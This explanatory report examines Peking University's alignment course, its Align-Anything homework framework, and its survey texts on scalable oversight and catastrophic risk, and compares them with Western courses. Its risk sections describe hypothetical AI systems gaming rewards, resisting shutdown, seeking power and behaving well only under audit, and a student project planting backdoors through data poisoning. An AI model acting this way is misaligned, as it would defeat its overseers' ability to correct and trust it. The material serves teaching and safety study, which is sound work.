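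Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an alternative that needs less memory. It freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. A typical weight matrix in a model of this size has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, LoRA trains two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4 per cent as many. The framework can also store the frozen weights in 4 bits each, reducing them from 14 GB to 3.5 GB. Both options are off in the sample settings, but a class with limited hardware would have good reason to turn them on.

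PPO is slower than DPO because the policy has to generate new answers throughout training. At the end of March 2025, the group connected its PPO trainer for text to vLLM, a program that generates text quickly, and reported that a run took 22 minutes instead of about 150. The group doesn't say which model or hardware it used. If students got similar speeds, they could try several settings in an afternoon.

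### What Ascend support means for students

Ascend is Huawei's family of AI processors. The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's most powerful processors to China since 2022, so a Chinese university has a practical reason to teach with software that also runs on domestic hardware. The group added support for Ascend in February 2025 and said it was developing the software jointly with Huawei's Ascend team. A researcher from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab also co-wrote the Align-Anything paper.

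The main benefit for students is that they can do the homework on whichever machines the university has available. The group tested the Ascend version on a server with eight processors and offers a ready-made software environment for it. It warns that users with a different setup may have to solve problems themselves. The documentation is written mainly for Nvidia processors. To free memory, its training loop calls a function from CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its processors, and its DPO command requires the location of CUDA.

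The faster PPO may not have been available to everyone. PKU-Alignment gives instructions for installing vLLM only on Nvidia hardware, and in February 2025 it described the version for Huawei's Ascend hardware as work in progress. Students on Huawei machines might have waited much longer for the same PPO exercise, unless the teachers had prepared something for them. The group hasn't published how much computing time students get or how the course divides them between the two kinds of hardware.

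### The missing assignments

Searches in English and Chinese turned up no assignment sheet, student report or student repository. The assignments may be on the course website, which the announcement links to. Student work could also be among the public copies of the framework (418 in May 2025), but a copy doesn't show whether its owner took the course.

It is impossible to tell how hard the homework is without seeing the assignments. It could be as easy as running DPO with two commands, because the group's scripts download the model and data automatically. A somewhat harder exercise would resemble Align-Anything's *Chameleon Plus Fine-Tuning Pipeline*, a tutorial for a model that handles both text and images. In that tutorial, the user first converts a dataset to tokens, then writes a training script and fills in the missing paths.

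The hardest exercises would involve changing an algorithm. Align-Anything's *Overview* encourages researchers to extend SimPO and KTO from text to other media, which would also make a good student project. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so a student would have to change the data format too. SimPO keeps the pairs but needs no frozen copy of the model. Its loss is

−ln σ( β ln π(y₁|x) / |y₁| − β ln π(y₂|x) / |y₂| − γ ),

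where y₁ is the preferred answer, |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win.

Suppose the preferred answer has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −40, and the rejected answer has 35 tokens and a log-probability of −35. The averages per token are −2 and −1. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the sigmoid's input is −4 + 2 − 1 = −3, and SimPO's loss is about 3.05. DPO's loss would start at 0.69, as it would for any pair. A student who implemented both would see why SimPO makes a large update on this pair from the first step. SimPO would also use 14 GB less memory in the example above.

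### Skills the code leaves out

These exercises teach students to prepare data, run and repair a large training job, and recognise an algorithm in its code. Engineers who do preference training use these skills daily, but students rarely get to practise them on models with billions of parameters. Nearly all of this is what the survey calls forward alignment. Students get some practice in assurance from the evaluation software, but the framework has no listed tools for interpretability, and students can't learn governance by running a training script. Lectures or written work may cover interpretability and governance.

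The code also starts after people have judged the answers. SPA-VL's answers are already marked as chosen or rejected, so a student can finish the whole run without asking who chose them or by what rules. It would be easy to add an exercise in which students label fifty pairs from BeaverTails by the group's published guidelines, count how often they agree, and debate the pairs they disagree on.

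## How do the materials treat scalable oversight and catastrophic risk?

Both of the group's survey texts treat these subjects as central to alignment. In the February 2024 edition of *AI Alignment*, scalable oversight takes up about six pages and RLHF about two. The edition also explains how a badly trained system could cause harm on a global scale. The Chinese paper by Ji and colleagues makes many of the same points in far less space, but omits two of the oversight methods and an important step in the argument about risk. Neither text shows how much of this Yang's students hear in class.

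### Why checking the answers gets hard

Suppose a company wants a model that summarises novels. In ordinary RLHF, annotators would choose the better of two summaries of the same book, but to choose carefully they would have to read the book first. At ten hours a book, 10,000 comparisons would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. Annotators who skip the reading will tend to choose the better-written summary, so the reward model will learn to score style.

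The survey *AI Alignment* gives two reasons for needing scalable oversight. One is cost, and the other is that some work, such as complex computer code and weather forecasts, is hard to judge however much time the annotator has. The group describes the candidate methods as promising directions that may not yet be in general use.

### Letting AI systems help with the feedback

The simplest response is to keep RLHF but have a language model give the feedback instead of human annotators, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Researchers write rules for good answers and try to provoke the model into breaking them. The model criticises and rewrites its bad answers, and the researchers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the less harmful one in each. Researchers train a reward model on those choices and use it for ordinary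 reinforcement learning. They developed this method partly because models trained with RLHF often avoided sensitive questions altogether.

RLAIF assumes that a model can apply written rules about as well as a person can. *AI Alignment* supports this with a 2023 comparison on summarisation, in which human evaluators found almost no overall difference between models trained on AI feedback and models trained on human feedback. This is good evidence that AI feedback can save money on tasks that people can judge, but much weaker evidence for tasks that they can't. The survey records no serious objection to RLAIF, though an obvious one is that the judging model may share the blind spots of the model it judges.

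The Chinese paper by Ji and colleagues credits the summarisation result to a different study, a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others on people working with a chatbot. This looks like a slip made in shortening the text.

That experiment belongs to a mixed approach, in which people still give the feedback but AI systems help them. For the novels, a model could summarise each chapter and then summarise the chapter summaries. A person can check one chapter summary against 20 pages, or the final summary against 20 chapter summaries, without reading the whole book. A model can also help by writing critiques. *AI Alignment* cites a 2022 study in which such critiques helped people find flaws they might have missed. In the Chinese paper, the flaws are ones the model might have missed, which reverses who is helping whom.

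Bowman and colleagues tested the mixed approach with "sandwiching", in which researchers choose questions that experts can answer but the participants can't, so the results can be marked reliably. People who worked with an unreliable language model did much better than either the model or the people alone.

Dividing up a task works only if the pieces contain everything that matters. For example, a small event in chapter 2 of a novel may explain the murder in chapter 19, but the person checking chapter 2 has no reason to insist on including it. The survey's own reservation is that these methods are elementary versions of a more powerful process that repeats the division of labour many times.

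### Iterated distillation and amplification

That process is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018. It starts with an assistant that imitates one person's decisions. In the amplification step, the person and many copies of the assistant split up a task too hard for either alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new assistant to do by itself what the whole team did. The cycle then repeats with copies of the new assistant.

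A person with 20 copies of an assistant that can summarise a chapter could summarise a novel. The next assistant would learn to summarise novels directly, and 20 copies of it could help the person write a history of the genre.

*AI Alignment* stresses that the distillation step needs "narrow" training, which rewards an assistant for reasonable individual choices instead of letting it reach a final result by any route. Narrow training limits what the assistant can discover but makes strange and harmful strategies less likely. The person directing copies of the assistant does the long-range planning.

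IDA relies on the assumption that errors don't build up from one round to the next. If each new assistant kept 98 per cent of the previous team's reliability, only about two thirds would remain after 20 rounds (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). IDA also needs a person who can divide a hard task into parts and delegate them, and not every task divides neatly. The survey reports considerable debate about whether the method is feasible, and says that its proposers had demonstrated it only in toy environments.

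The survey illustrates IDA with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Self-play produced better games than the program's first guesses would have, and training on those games improved the guesses. The analogy helps explain IDA's mechanism but overstates its safety. AlphaZero is continually corrected because the rules of Go determine who won each game, but no such rule determines whether an assistant has remained faithful to what a person wanted.

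### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling uses trained agents to help people judge the next agent. Developers first train a simple agent on ordinary human feedback. People then use it to evaluate a harder task, and their judgements train a reward model for the next agent. That agent helps people evaluate a still harder task, and so on.

The main example in *AI Alignment* is an agent that designs a city. Nobody can judge a whole city plan at a glance, so one helper evaluates the traffic system. Traffic is also hard to judge, so other helpers check road width, vehicle flow and public transport. The group compares this to a large company, where a chief executive decides on the advice of managers who rely on their own staff.

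The key assumption is that judging a result is easier than producing it. This is often true of puzzles such as sudoku, which take much longer to solve than to check. The city example is less convincing because, as the survey itself notes, many faults in a city plan may appear only after long use. Each specialist helper would approve its own part of a plan in which a road is wide enough and carries its traffic smoothly but cuts a school off from the homes around it.

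The survey also lists more general objections. Errors can build up, as in IDA. The reward model has to be accurate, and people need tools that can reveal when an agent is deceiving them. Reward modelling also doesn't necessarily produce the narrow, predictable agents that IDA needs. The advantage of reward modelling is that people only have to give feedback, which is usually easier and more reliable than demonstrating the task.

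### Debate

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns defending their own answer and attacking the other's. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system gains from exposing its opponent's mistakes. For example, a judge who hasn't read a novel could still settle a dispute about who the murderer is if one debater quotes a page that contradicts the other.

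Debate works if it is generally easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood. *AI Alignment* lists several reasons to doubt this. The judge may not understand the concepts the debaters use, and a system trained to win may learn persuasive tricks. There may also be too many decisions to judge. A robot might need a separate debate for every movement, so developers would have to train a model to predict the human judge's verdicts, which brings back the problems of reward models.

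Another objection is that the dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, one so long that nobody can locate its error. If an argument has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, every step looks safe, but the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The honest debater can truthfully say that there is probably a mistake somewhere but cannot show the judge where it is.

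Beth Barnes, who studied such failures, suggested cross-examination, in which a debater can question the opponent about an earlier claim and show the judge any answers that contradict it. This makes it harder for debaters to change their story mid-debate, but a dishonest debater with one consistent, very long story would still be difficult to catch.

By early 2024, the evidence for debate was encouraging but limited. The survey cites experiments in which weaker models judged debates between stronger ones, and in which more persuasive expert debaters helped non-experts identify the truth. In another experiment, debating models tended to converge on one answer, though not necessarily the right one, so agreement between debaters is a poor test of accuracy.

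In the Chinese paper, Ji and colleagues keep the assumption about truth but leave out obfuscated arguments and cross-examination. They mainly discuss questions that are too complex or too large to show a judge in full. Their example is an image of 100 million pixels, one hundredth the size of the ten-billion-pixel image in the English survey.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The methods so far are meant to strengthen supervision, whereas cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is meant to remove the AI system's reason to cheat. According to *AI Alignment*, many failures occur because a system confidently pursues its specified goal, even when that goal is wrong. In CIRL, the system isn't given its exact goal. It is told only that it shares the human's goal and that the human's behavior is the only evidence of what that goal is.

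The survey writes the situation as a game

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, γ, r, Θ, P₀⟩.

S is the set of possible states of the world, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Both players receive the same reward r, which depends on a hidden parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Θ is the set of possible values of θ, and P₀ gives the initial probabilities of the state of the world and of θ. The robot chooses actions while trying to infer θ from what the human does.

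Suppose a robot that writes summaries doesn't know whether its user wants to learn the ending, and puts the chance at 60 per cent. A correct guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores −1, and asking first subtracts 0.1. Guessing that the user wants the ending scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while asking and then doing what the user wants scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the robot asks. It has no reason to manipulate the user's answer, since that would only make the answer less informative.

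But if the robot becomes 99 per cent sure, guessing is worth 0.98 and it stops asking. With these numbers, it stops asking once it is 95 per cent confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. CIRL therefore depends on an accurate model of how people's behavior reflects their wishes. The survey says such a model is hard to obtain, and notes that some early work has been criticized for assuming that people always play their part in the game optimally. Another difficulty is that a robot may serve several people who want different things, which requires social choice methods.

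The Chinese account by Ji and colleagues is nearly as detailed on the basic idea, but has neither the formula nor these objections.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Weak-to-strong generalization is meant for cases where the survey's other methods might fail because judging an answer is no easier than producing it. For example, finding a hidden flaw in a large program can be harder than inserting one.

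*AI Alignment* describes 2023 experiments in which researchers trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those new labels. The larger model did better than the small one in language classification, chess puzzles and reward modelling, even though some of the labels it was trained on were wrong.

The small model stands in for a human supervisor, and the large one for an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. If the small model got 60 per cent of questions right, and the large one got 70 per cent after learning from it, the supervision would have brought out ability that the small model didn't have. But if the large model could reach 80 per cent when trained on correct labels, half of the possible gain would still be missing. According to the survey, such a gap remained in the experiments.

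The method assumes that the stronger model already has the relevant knowledge and that imperfect labels can bring it out. The main objection is that the researchers could mark the stronger model's answers because they knew the right ones, whereas human supervisors of a much more capable system wouldn't know them and might mistake a confident error for superior knowledge.

The survey cites proposals by the alignment researcher Jan Leike for combining this approach with scalable oversight, for instance by dividing a task into small pieces and supervising each one. It also cites a 2024 framework by Ji and others that repeats amplification and distillation with the help of an external model. The Chinese paper by Ji and colleagues has no section on either IDA or weak-to-strong generalization, so someone who read only that paper would miss the alternative for tasks where judging the work is as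 hard as doing it.

These experiments all date from early 2024 or before, so their models are now several generations old. The experiments show that assisted supervision can work in controlled settings where someone knows the answer, but not that any of the methods would keep working as the gap between supervisor and system grows.

### The warning about extinction

In May 2023, several hundred AI experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. By February 2024, *AI Alignment* mentioned the statement in its introduction but no longer in its abstract. Ji and colleagues quote it in the abstract of the Chinese paper, published in July 2024.

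The English introduction supports the concern about catastrophic risk with two opinion surveys. Among researchers who had published at two major machine-learning conferences in 2021, the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. In the other survey, 36 per cent of researchers in natural language processing thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of all-out nuclear war. The group warns that such results depend on how the questions are worded. The surveys show that the concern is common among specialists, but they don't establish that it is correct.

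The group also distinguishes existential risk from extinction. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, which could happen even if people survived but lived under permanently bad conditions. In the Chinese paper, Ji and colleagues lose this distinction by defining existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term survival.

*AI Alignment* presents the argument for large-scale risk as a chain of four events: people build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, the systems pursue large-scale goals, those goals conflict with human intentions, and so people lose control of the future. The survey calls the likelihood of these events "non-trivial" but gives no probabilities. Differences in the estimate for each step compound. If each step has a 50 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole chain has a 6 per cent chance, compared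 with 41 per cent if each step has an 80 per cent chance.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

The survey traces most alignment failures to two causes. One is reward hacking, in which a system exploits the gap between the reward and what its designers wanted. In an extreme form, called reward tampering, the system interferes with the process that produces the reward. It might deliberately write answers that are hard for people to evaluate.

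The other cause is goal misgeneralization, which can occur even if the reward is perfect. Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it had to reach a coin. When they moved the coin in testing, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still handle the game's obstacles well, but it had learned the wrong goal.

The group accepts that the boundary between goal misgeneralization and reward hacking can be vague. *AI Alignment* describes an experiment in which a robotic hand was supposed to grasp a ball while a person judged its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to position itself so that it only appeared to hold the ball. The survey uses this to illustrate goal misgeneralization, because the system pursued approval instead of the task. But the approval was also the reward, so the case fits reward hacking at least as well.

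Human feedback can cause problems even when nobody is fooled. In the survey's example, action A always produces a value of 1, while action B produces 10 in 40 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest. Someone who compares single outcomes will prefer A 60 per cent of the time, although B is worth 4 on average. Comparisons record which outcome was better but not by how much. Annotators may also deliberately give misleading answers.

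### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

A wrong goal in a weak system usually causes a small, visible failure. *AI Alignment* names four features that make a system more useful but could also make a wrong goal more dangerous. The system may understand its own situation, including when people are testing it. It may pursue goals over long periods. It may search internally for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one used in training. It may also have access to websites, money or other resources.

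An AI system that manages investments might learn to maximise the returns it reports. With little power, it might overvalue assets that are hard to price. With more resources, it could manipulate the market. It would also have a reason to prevent its operators from switching it off, because it could not report returns while off. If it could recognise audits, it could behave well only during them.

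Resisting shutdown and acquiring resources are examples of power-seeking. The argument is that a system could seek power without wanting it for its own sake, because power helps with almost any goal. The survey cites a 2021 proof that optimal policies tend to seek power in a standard mathematical model of decision-making, under certain assumptions. The proof makes the argument more precise, but trained systems are not optimal and the real world may not fit the assumptions. The survey also cites a 2023 study that found significant tendencies in language models to suggest power-seeking behavior, which RLHF strengthened. That finding should matter to any course built around RLHF, although suggesting an action in reply to a prompt is different from carrying it out.

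Behaving well only under supervision is a form of deceptive alignment. The survey's clearest evidence is the simulated evolution experiment, in which agents reproduced more slowly during evaluation. Its example of language models that give wrong answers despite being able to give better ones is less convincing, because the models may be repeating mistakes from their training text. A footnote in the survey offers a similar explanation for a related finding, that models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less educated.

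It is least certain how these behaviors would lead to a global catastrophe. Powerful systems might break into computers, copy themselves, manipulate people or control weapons. The group acknowledges that some features that would worsen misalignment are speculative, but thinks researchers should discuss them before it is too late to intervene.

Ji and colleagues weaken this argument by shortening it. Their list of dangerous behaviors includes deceptive alignment, manipulation and ethical violations, but not power-seeking. They mention power-seeking elsewhere without explaining why a system would seek power. Readers of the Chinese paper learn that experts worry about extinction, but not the main reason to think a system with an ordinary goal might resist human control.

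Both texts also discuss catastrophes that don't require a misaligned system. A terrorist could use AI to help make a biological weapon, and the group mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to build such weapons without AI. The group places this kind of misuse outside alignment because the system would be doing what its user wanted. That is hard to reconcile with the group's own Safe RLHF, an alignment method that trains models to refuse harmful users. The two positions are compatible only if alignment includes society's values as well as the user's wishes, and the survey sometimes uses the word in this broader sense and sometimes means only the user's wishes.

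### What the group proposes

The proposals begin with evaluation. *AI Alignment* calls for tests of dangerous capabilities and extreme risks, along with red teaming. According to Ji and colleagues, even the most advanced systems of the time generally failed red teaming. The Chinese paper adds an example from other researchers, who put language models into text adventure games and recorded whether the models deceived, manipulated or betrayed other characters. Games allow researchers to test behavior that would be too dangerous to try in reality, but a system with enough awareness of its situation might recognize the game as a test.

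Interpretability is meant to fill that gap by looking inside the system, and the group also expects it to improve feedback during training. Neither text presents it as a finished solution, though recursive reward modelling and the detection of deceptive alignment both depend on it.

Competition between developers is part of the case for governance. If one developer delays a release to run more tests, its rivals may overtake it, so each company can have a reason to hurry even if all of them would prefer to move more slowly and safely. *AI Alignment* concludes that national and international policies may have to hold every developer to common standards.

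Ji and colleagues propose agreements between countries to avoid an AI arms race, and agreements across the industry to prevent careless development. At the end of the paper, they also ask for research to make governance workable. Regulators need evaluations of extreme risks, ways to oversee computing power, and mechanisms that let outsiders verify developers' claims about their systems. This research is more useful than a general call for cooperation because it could start without an international treaty.

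The Chinese discussion of governance defines catastrophe loosely. Under the heading of global catastrophic risks, it includes racial and gender bias that AI could pass on to later generations. It doesn't return to extinction or to systems that escape human control. A second heading, about as long, covers sharing the benefits of AI more equally between regions. Bias and regional inequality are serious problems, but addressing them would require different policies from preventing the loss of control.

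### Does any of this reach the students?

No public record shows that the Peking University course includes a lecture on scalable oversight or catastrophic risk. The catalogue description mentions neither topic, but the survey's companion website has a tutorial on oversight. Yang is an author of both survey texts, so he knows the material.

The outline of Yang's cancelled ICML tutorial has no heading for oversight or catastrophic risk, which suggests different priorities. Its opening topic, "Why Alignment Matters", could have included the warning about extinction. The material on verifiers and process rewards is closer to oversight, since both replace some human judgement. But a verifier needs a definite test for correctness, while debate and recursive reward modelling are meant for cases without one.

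A conference tutorial on language model methods has a narrower purpose than a university course, so its outline is only indirect evidence about the lectures. The group's 2025 papers on preference games and Safe RLHF-V have a similar focus, improving how models learn from judgements that people can already make. If the course follows this work, students would probably learn the mathematics of preference training in detail, and encounter oversight and catastrophic risk as reasons for studying alignment or as problems for later research.

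## How does the teaching compare with alignment courses at Western universities?

Western alignment courses differ widely. At one American university, about half the sessions are about learning goals from human behavior and feedback. At another, students hear guest speakers on content moderation, AI's effects on jobs, and models that deceive their developers. Neither course spends many sessions on catastrophic risk. The lecture list of Yang and Zhu's course at Peking University isn't public, so only a partial comparison is possible, based on the course's catalogue entry, its homework software and the group's other materials.

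### Four recent courses

Regular university courses on alignment are new. When the University of Toronto offered one in winter 2024, its instructor knew of only four earlier ones at major universities, three of them less than six months old. The first half of the Toronto course covered idealised AI systems, such as a planner that always finds the best plan, because researchers can often prove how such a system would behave. The second half was about language models and included RLHF, interpretability and scalable oversight. The newer courses mostly start from existing systems.

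The computer scientist Boaz Barak taught Harvard's graduate course *CS 2881R: AI Safety* in fall 2025. It met once a week for nearly three hours. One session covered how developers train modern language models. Others covered jailbreaks and security, the written rules that companies set for their models, interpretability, emotional reliance on chatbots, and military uses of AI.

Peter Henderson's 2025 seminar at Princeton University, *COS 598A*, has three headings: specification and robustness, assurance, and governance. Assurance and governance are also the two parts of backward alignment in the Peking University group's textbook-like survey. The seminar gave them seven of its ten topical sessions (one also covered alignment in multi-agent systems), while backward alignment takes up 18 of the 41 pages in the survey's four main parts. By this measure, the seminar put more weight on checking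 and governing AI systems than the survey does.

Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) is the shortest of the four courses. Fazl Barez taught it over five days in October, with morning lectures open to all Oxford students and afternoon labs for students on one doctoral programme. The fifth day was for guest speakers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Scott Niekum's *CS 690S* (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst is the course closest to Yang's research. It began with behavior cloning, which trains a system to copy what a person does. The method's weakness is that a driving system that drifts slightly out of its lane is soon in a situation that no demonstration covered. The course then covered inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from a person's actions what reward they are pursuing.

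One version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people choose an option with a probability proportional to e^reward. Suppose a commuter can take route A, with a reward of 2, or route B, with a reward of 1. The probability of choosing A is

e² / (e² + e¹) = 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73.

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so a student who has seen a robot infer a driver's goals this way already knows the math behind a reward model. The UMass course spent about six weeks on such material before reaching RLHF, and roughly 13 of its 24 taught sessions were about learning behavior or objectives from people.

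### Counting the sessions

The table below counts scheduled class sessions, including those for student presentations and guests. A session counts towards a subject if its title names the subject. A session with a more general title counts if at least half of its listed readings are about the subject, or at least half of its listed topics if no readings are listed. No session counts towards more than one subject.

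In this comparison, reinforcement learning from AI feedback counts as scalable oversight, as it does in the group's survey. Sessions on scheming (a model hiding its aims from its developers), deception and runaway self-improvement count as catastrophic risk, because these are ways people might lose control of an AI system.

Princeton's session of 12 February 2025 was the hardest to classify. It had the general title "Alignment" and covered how to specify the right rewards. Of the 18 suggested readings, five were about RLHF, and two more, on reward modelling and on early language assistants, were closely related. Others dealt with goal misgeneralization, specification gaming and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Seven out of 18 is less than half, so the session doesn't count as preference learning. The following week's session, "Scalable Oversight", does count, although eight of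 its 15 readings were about specifying values and rules.

The table also includes three comparisons that are not alignment courses at Western universities. Stanford's CS336 is a course on building language models. BlueDot, which is not a university, offers a course on alignment. ICML's *Alignment for LLMs* is the outline of Yang's cancelled tutorial.

| Course or text | Date | Level | Sessions | Preference learning | Scalable oversight | Catastrophic risk |
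|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Fall 2025 | Graduate | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Princeton University | Spring 2025 | Advanced seminar | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Oxford | October 2025 | Doctoral, with open lectures | 5 (full days) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UMass | Spring 2026 | Graduate | 26 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Stanford (language-model course) | Spring 2026 | Students with deep-learning experience | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
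| BlueDot (not a university) | Undated | Not given | 12 units | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Peking University course | Fall 2024, probably also spring 2025 | Undergraduate and graduate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| ICML tutorial outline (not a syllabus) | July 2025, cancelled | Researchers and practitioners | 16 topics | 11 topics | 0 | 0 |
| The group's survey (not a syllabus) | February 2024 edition | Researchers new to alignment | None | About 2 pages on RLHF | About 6 pages | Spread across several parts |

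A course with a zero may still have taught the subject. Harvard, Princeton and Oxford each taught RLHF in a session that also covered other topics. The rule especially understates Oxford's coverage, since a single day there included RLHF, evaluation and scalable oversight, followed by a three-hour lab on RLHF and a related method.

Some of the counts would change under slightly different rules. If only sessions named after risk or harm counted as catastrophic risk, Harvard would have none and UMass would have one, "AI risks", which could also cover smaller harms. If AI feedback counted as preference learning, UMass would have five sessions on preference learning and one on scalable oversight. Syllabi are also plans, which can change during a term. Harvard scheduled its final presentations for 4 December, but according to the head teaching assistant, students presented their posters on the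 10th.

### Do Chinese courses teach methods and Western courses teach risk?

The table shows that only four of the 56 sessions in the four Western alignment courses were mainly about catastrophic risk, even under the broad definition. Another four, all at UMass, were mainly about preference learning, and three were mainly about scalable oversight. Most of the rest dealt with subjects such as robustness, interpretability, evaluation and governance.

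Harvard comes closest to the stereotype. It had a session on scheming and deception with guests from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which both study such behavior. Another session, on recursive self-improvement, covered what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. But much of the reading for that session was forecasts and economic models of growth, so students spent at least some of the time on whether progress would accelerate rather than whether it would end badly.

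The newest edition of the Harvard course has a similar mixture. Barak (2026) lists the first six lectures for fall 2026, which include cyber capabilities, model training, self-improvement and the economics of AI. Forecasters cover runaway AI. John Schulman gives the sixth lecture, on grading and reward hacking. He was lead author on the paper that introduced PPO, the standard method for training against reward models.

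The Chinese half of the contrast is harder to test, because the course's syllabus isn't public and outsiders can't count its lectures. One research group also couldn't represent a whole country's teaching. Still, the group explains at length in its published survey how a badly trained system might cause a global catastrophe, which doesn't fit the stereotype. Other teaching in Beijing also goes beyond training methods. A short course for graduate students and professionals, which Tsinghua University (2025) listed for April 2025, covered hallucinations and adversarial attacks as well as alignment with human values.

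A narrower difference is that Yang's tutorial outline focuses more on preference learning. Eleven of its 16 topics are about preference learning, compared with four of 26 sessions at UMass, the Western alignment course with the most sessions on it. All four Western courses also have a session on interpretability, which is missing from the outline. But Yang planned the tutorial to introduce one set of methods to a conference audience, and he would have had good reason to cover more in a full term.

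The UMass course and the tutorial also differ considerably in the methods they teach. Niekum covered earlier work on robots that learn from demonstrations, and presented RLHF as a recent way of learning what people want. Yang's outline starts with RLHF and continues to preference games and to rewards that a program can check. The two may overlap only on RLHF.

### What students do

The evidence is better for coursework than for lectures. Students at Peking University do their homework on PKU-Alignment's Align-Anything, though the assignments aren't public. Western students also train models, but how much they read, argue and do original research varies a lot.

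Harvard built its course around replication. Barak explained in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) that students from Harvard and MIT had to submit "Homework Zero" to apply. *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, written by students, describes the task as replicating a paper on emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is the finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations.

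*Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, describes the later work. The course drew 274 expressions of interest, and about 69 students took it. For the midterm, they recreated one of five safety papers and added a small twist, such as testing a result on a different model. For the final project, students produced a paper of five to ten pages and a poster, with most working in groups of two to four. Groups could claim about $50 for the midterm and $500 for the final project, though most used much less. At most of the cloud prices that Stanford listed in March 2026, $500 would buy roughly 67 to 100 hours on one of Nvidia's powerful B200 processors.

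Some student projects required a lot of model training. For example, Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), a page of student work, describes a project on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The students fine-tuned 175 copies of an eight-billion-parameter model, varying the share of poisoned examples in the data. The backdoor worked half the time when about 3.6 per cent of the examples were poisoned. Near that level, training on the same data produced a backdoor in some runs but not in others.

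In another Harvard project, students trained a model on the Peking University group's PKU-SafeRLHF dataset using evolution strategies, which make small random changes to a model's parameters and move towards the changes that score best. They report that 250 training examples were enough to produce "helpful refusals" and to outperform Safe RLHF benchmarks. One student project isn't strong evidence that the method is better, and on another task the students found that it avoided reward hacking only within a narrow range of settings. But the project shows that the Peking University group's materials reach students on a course that covers very different topics.

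Princeton's seminar put more emphasis on argument. Debates about research papers made up 35 per cent of the grade. In each one, a presenter summarised a paper, two students defended it and two criticised it. Critics who called the experiments unconvincing had to say which experiments were missing. The rest of the class scored the paper before and after the debate, on the kind of scale conference reviewers use. Another 15 per cent was for participation, including at least four written responses to readings. The remaining half was for a team project, which began with a short grant proposal.

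The UMass course required the most regular mix of reading and programming. Students wrote critiques of the assigned papers before each class, and implemented and tested machine-learning algorithms in programming assignments. The critiques, programming assignments and short quizzes each counted for 20 per cent of the grade, and the final programming project counted for 40. Niekum allowed generative AI for everything except the quizzes, which he used to check that students had understood the work they handed in.

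Oxford's four afternoon labs each covered a different part of the field. On Monday, students worked with simple grid worlds in which an agent exploits a badly specified goal or learns the wrong one. Tuesday's lab was on RLHF and Constitutional AI, a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. On Wednesday, they practised activation patching, which copies some of a model's internal activity from one run into another to find out what caused an answer. The last lab was a policy exercise. Doctoral students also wrote 1,500 words on one way alignment can fail, due three days after the course ended.

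Four of BlueDot's 12 units are for projects. They cover testing a project quickly, developing it over two units, and publishing the results. Earlier units include one on human and AI feedback and another on scalable oversight, so the course is closer to the Western university seminars than to a course on building language models.

A ready-made framework such as Align-Anything helps with some of these tasks much more than others. Students could use it for Oxford's RLHF lab or to compare algorithms in a UMass project, but they would need different tools for activation patching. With a framework, students may also do less of the work themselves. The Harvard teaching assistant wanted replications to include a meaningful change, so that students had to do more than run a coding assistant on existing code. The same concern applies to homework that uses Align-Anything's ready-made scripts, though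 Yang and Zhu may well require changes too.

### A fairer match: courses on language models

According to Zhu's catalogue line, the Peking University course centres on language models, algorithms, hardware and accelerated computing. None of the four Western alignment courses covers that range, but Stanford's CS336, which Percy Liang and Tatsu Hashimoto taught in spring 2026, does.

Its 19 sessions follow the steps of building a language model. After tokens and model architectures, one lecture covers graphics processors and Google's equivalent, another covers kernels (the small programs that run on such chips), and two cover dividing work among many processors. Two more cover scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with more data and computing power. The later lectures cover evaluation, data and post-training (the training stages after pre-training).

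CS336 covers alignment near the end. Lecture 15 is on SFT and RLHF, lecture 16 is on reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, and lecture 17 is listed as "Alignment - multimodality". These topics are also the main components of Align-Anything. CS336 has no session dedicated to scalable oversight or catastrophic risk, but this is not evidence of an American view of AI risk.

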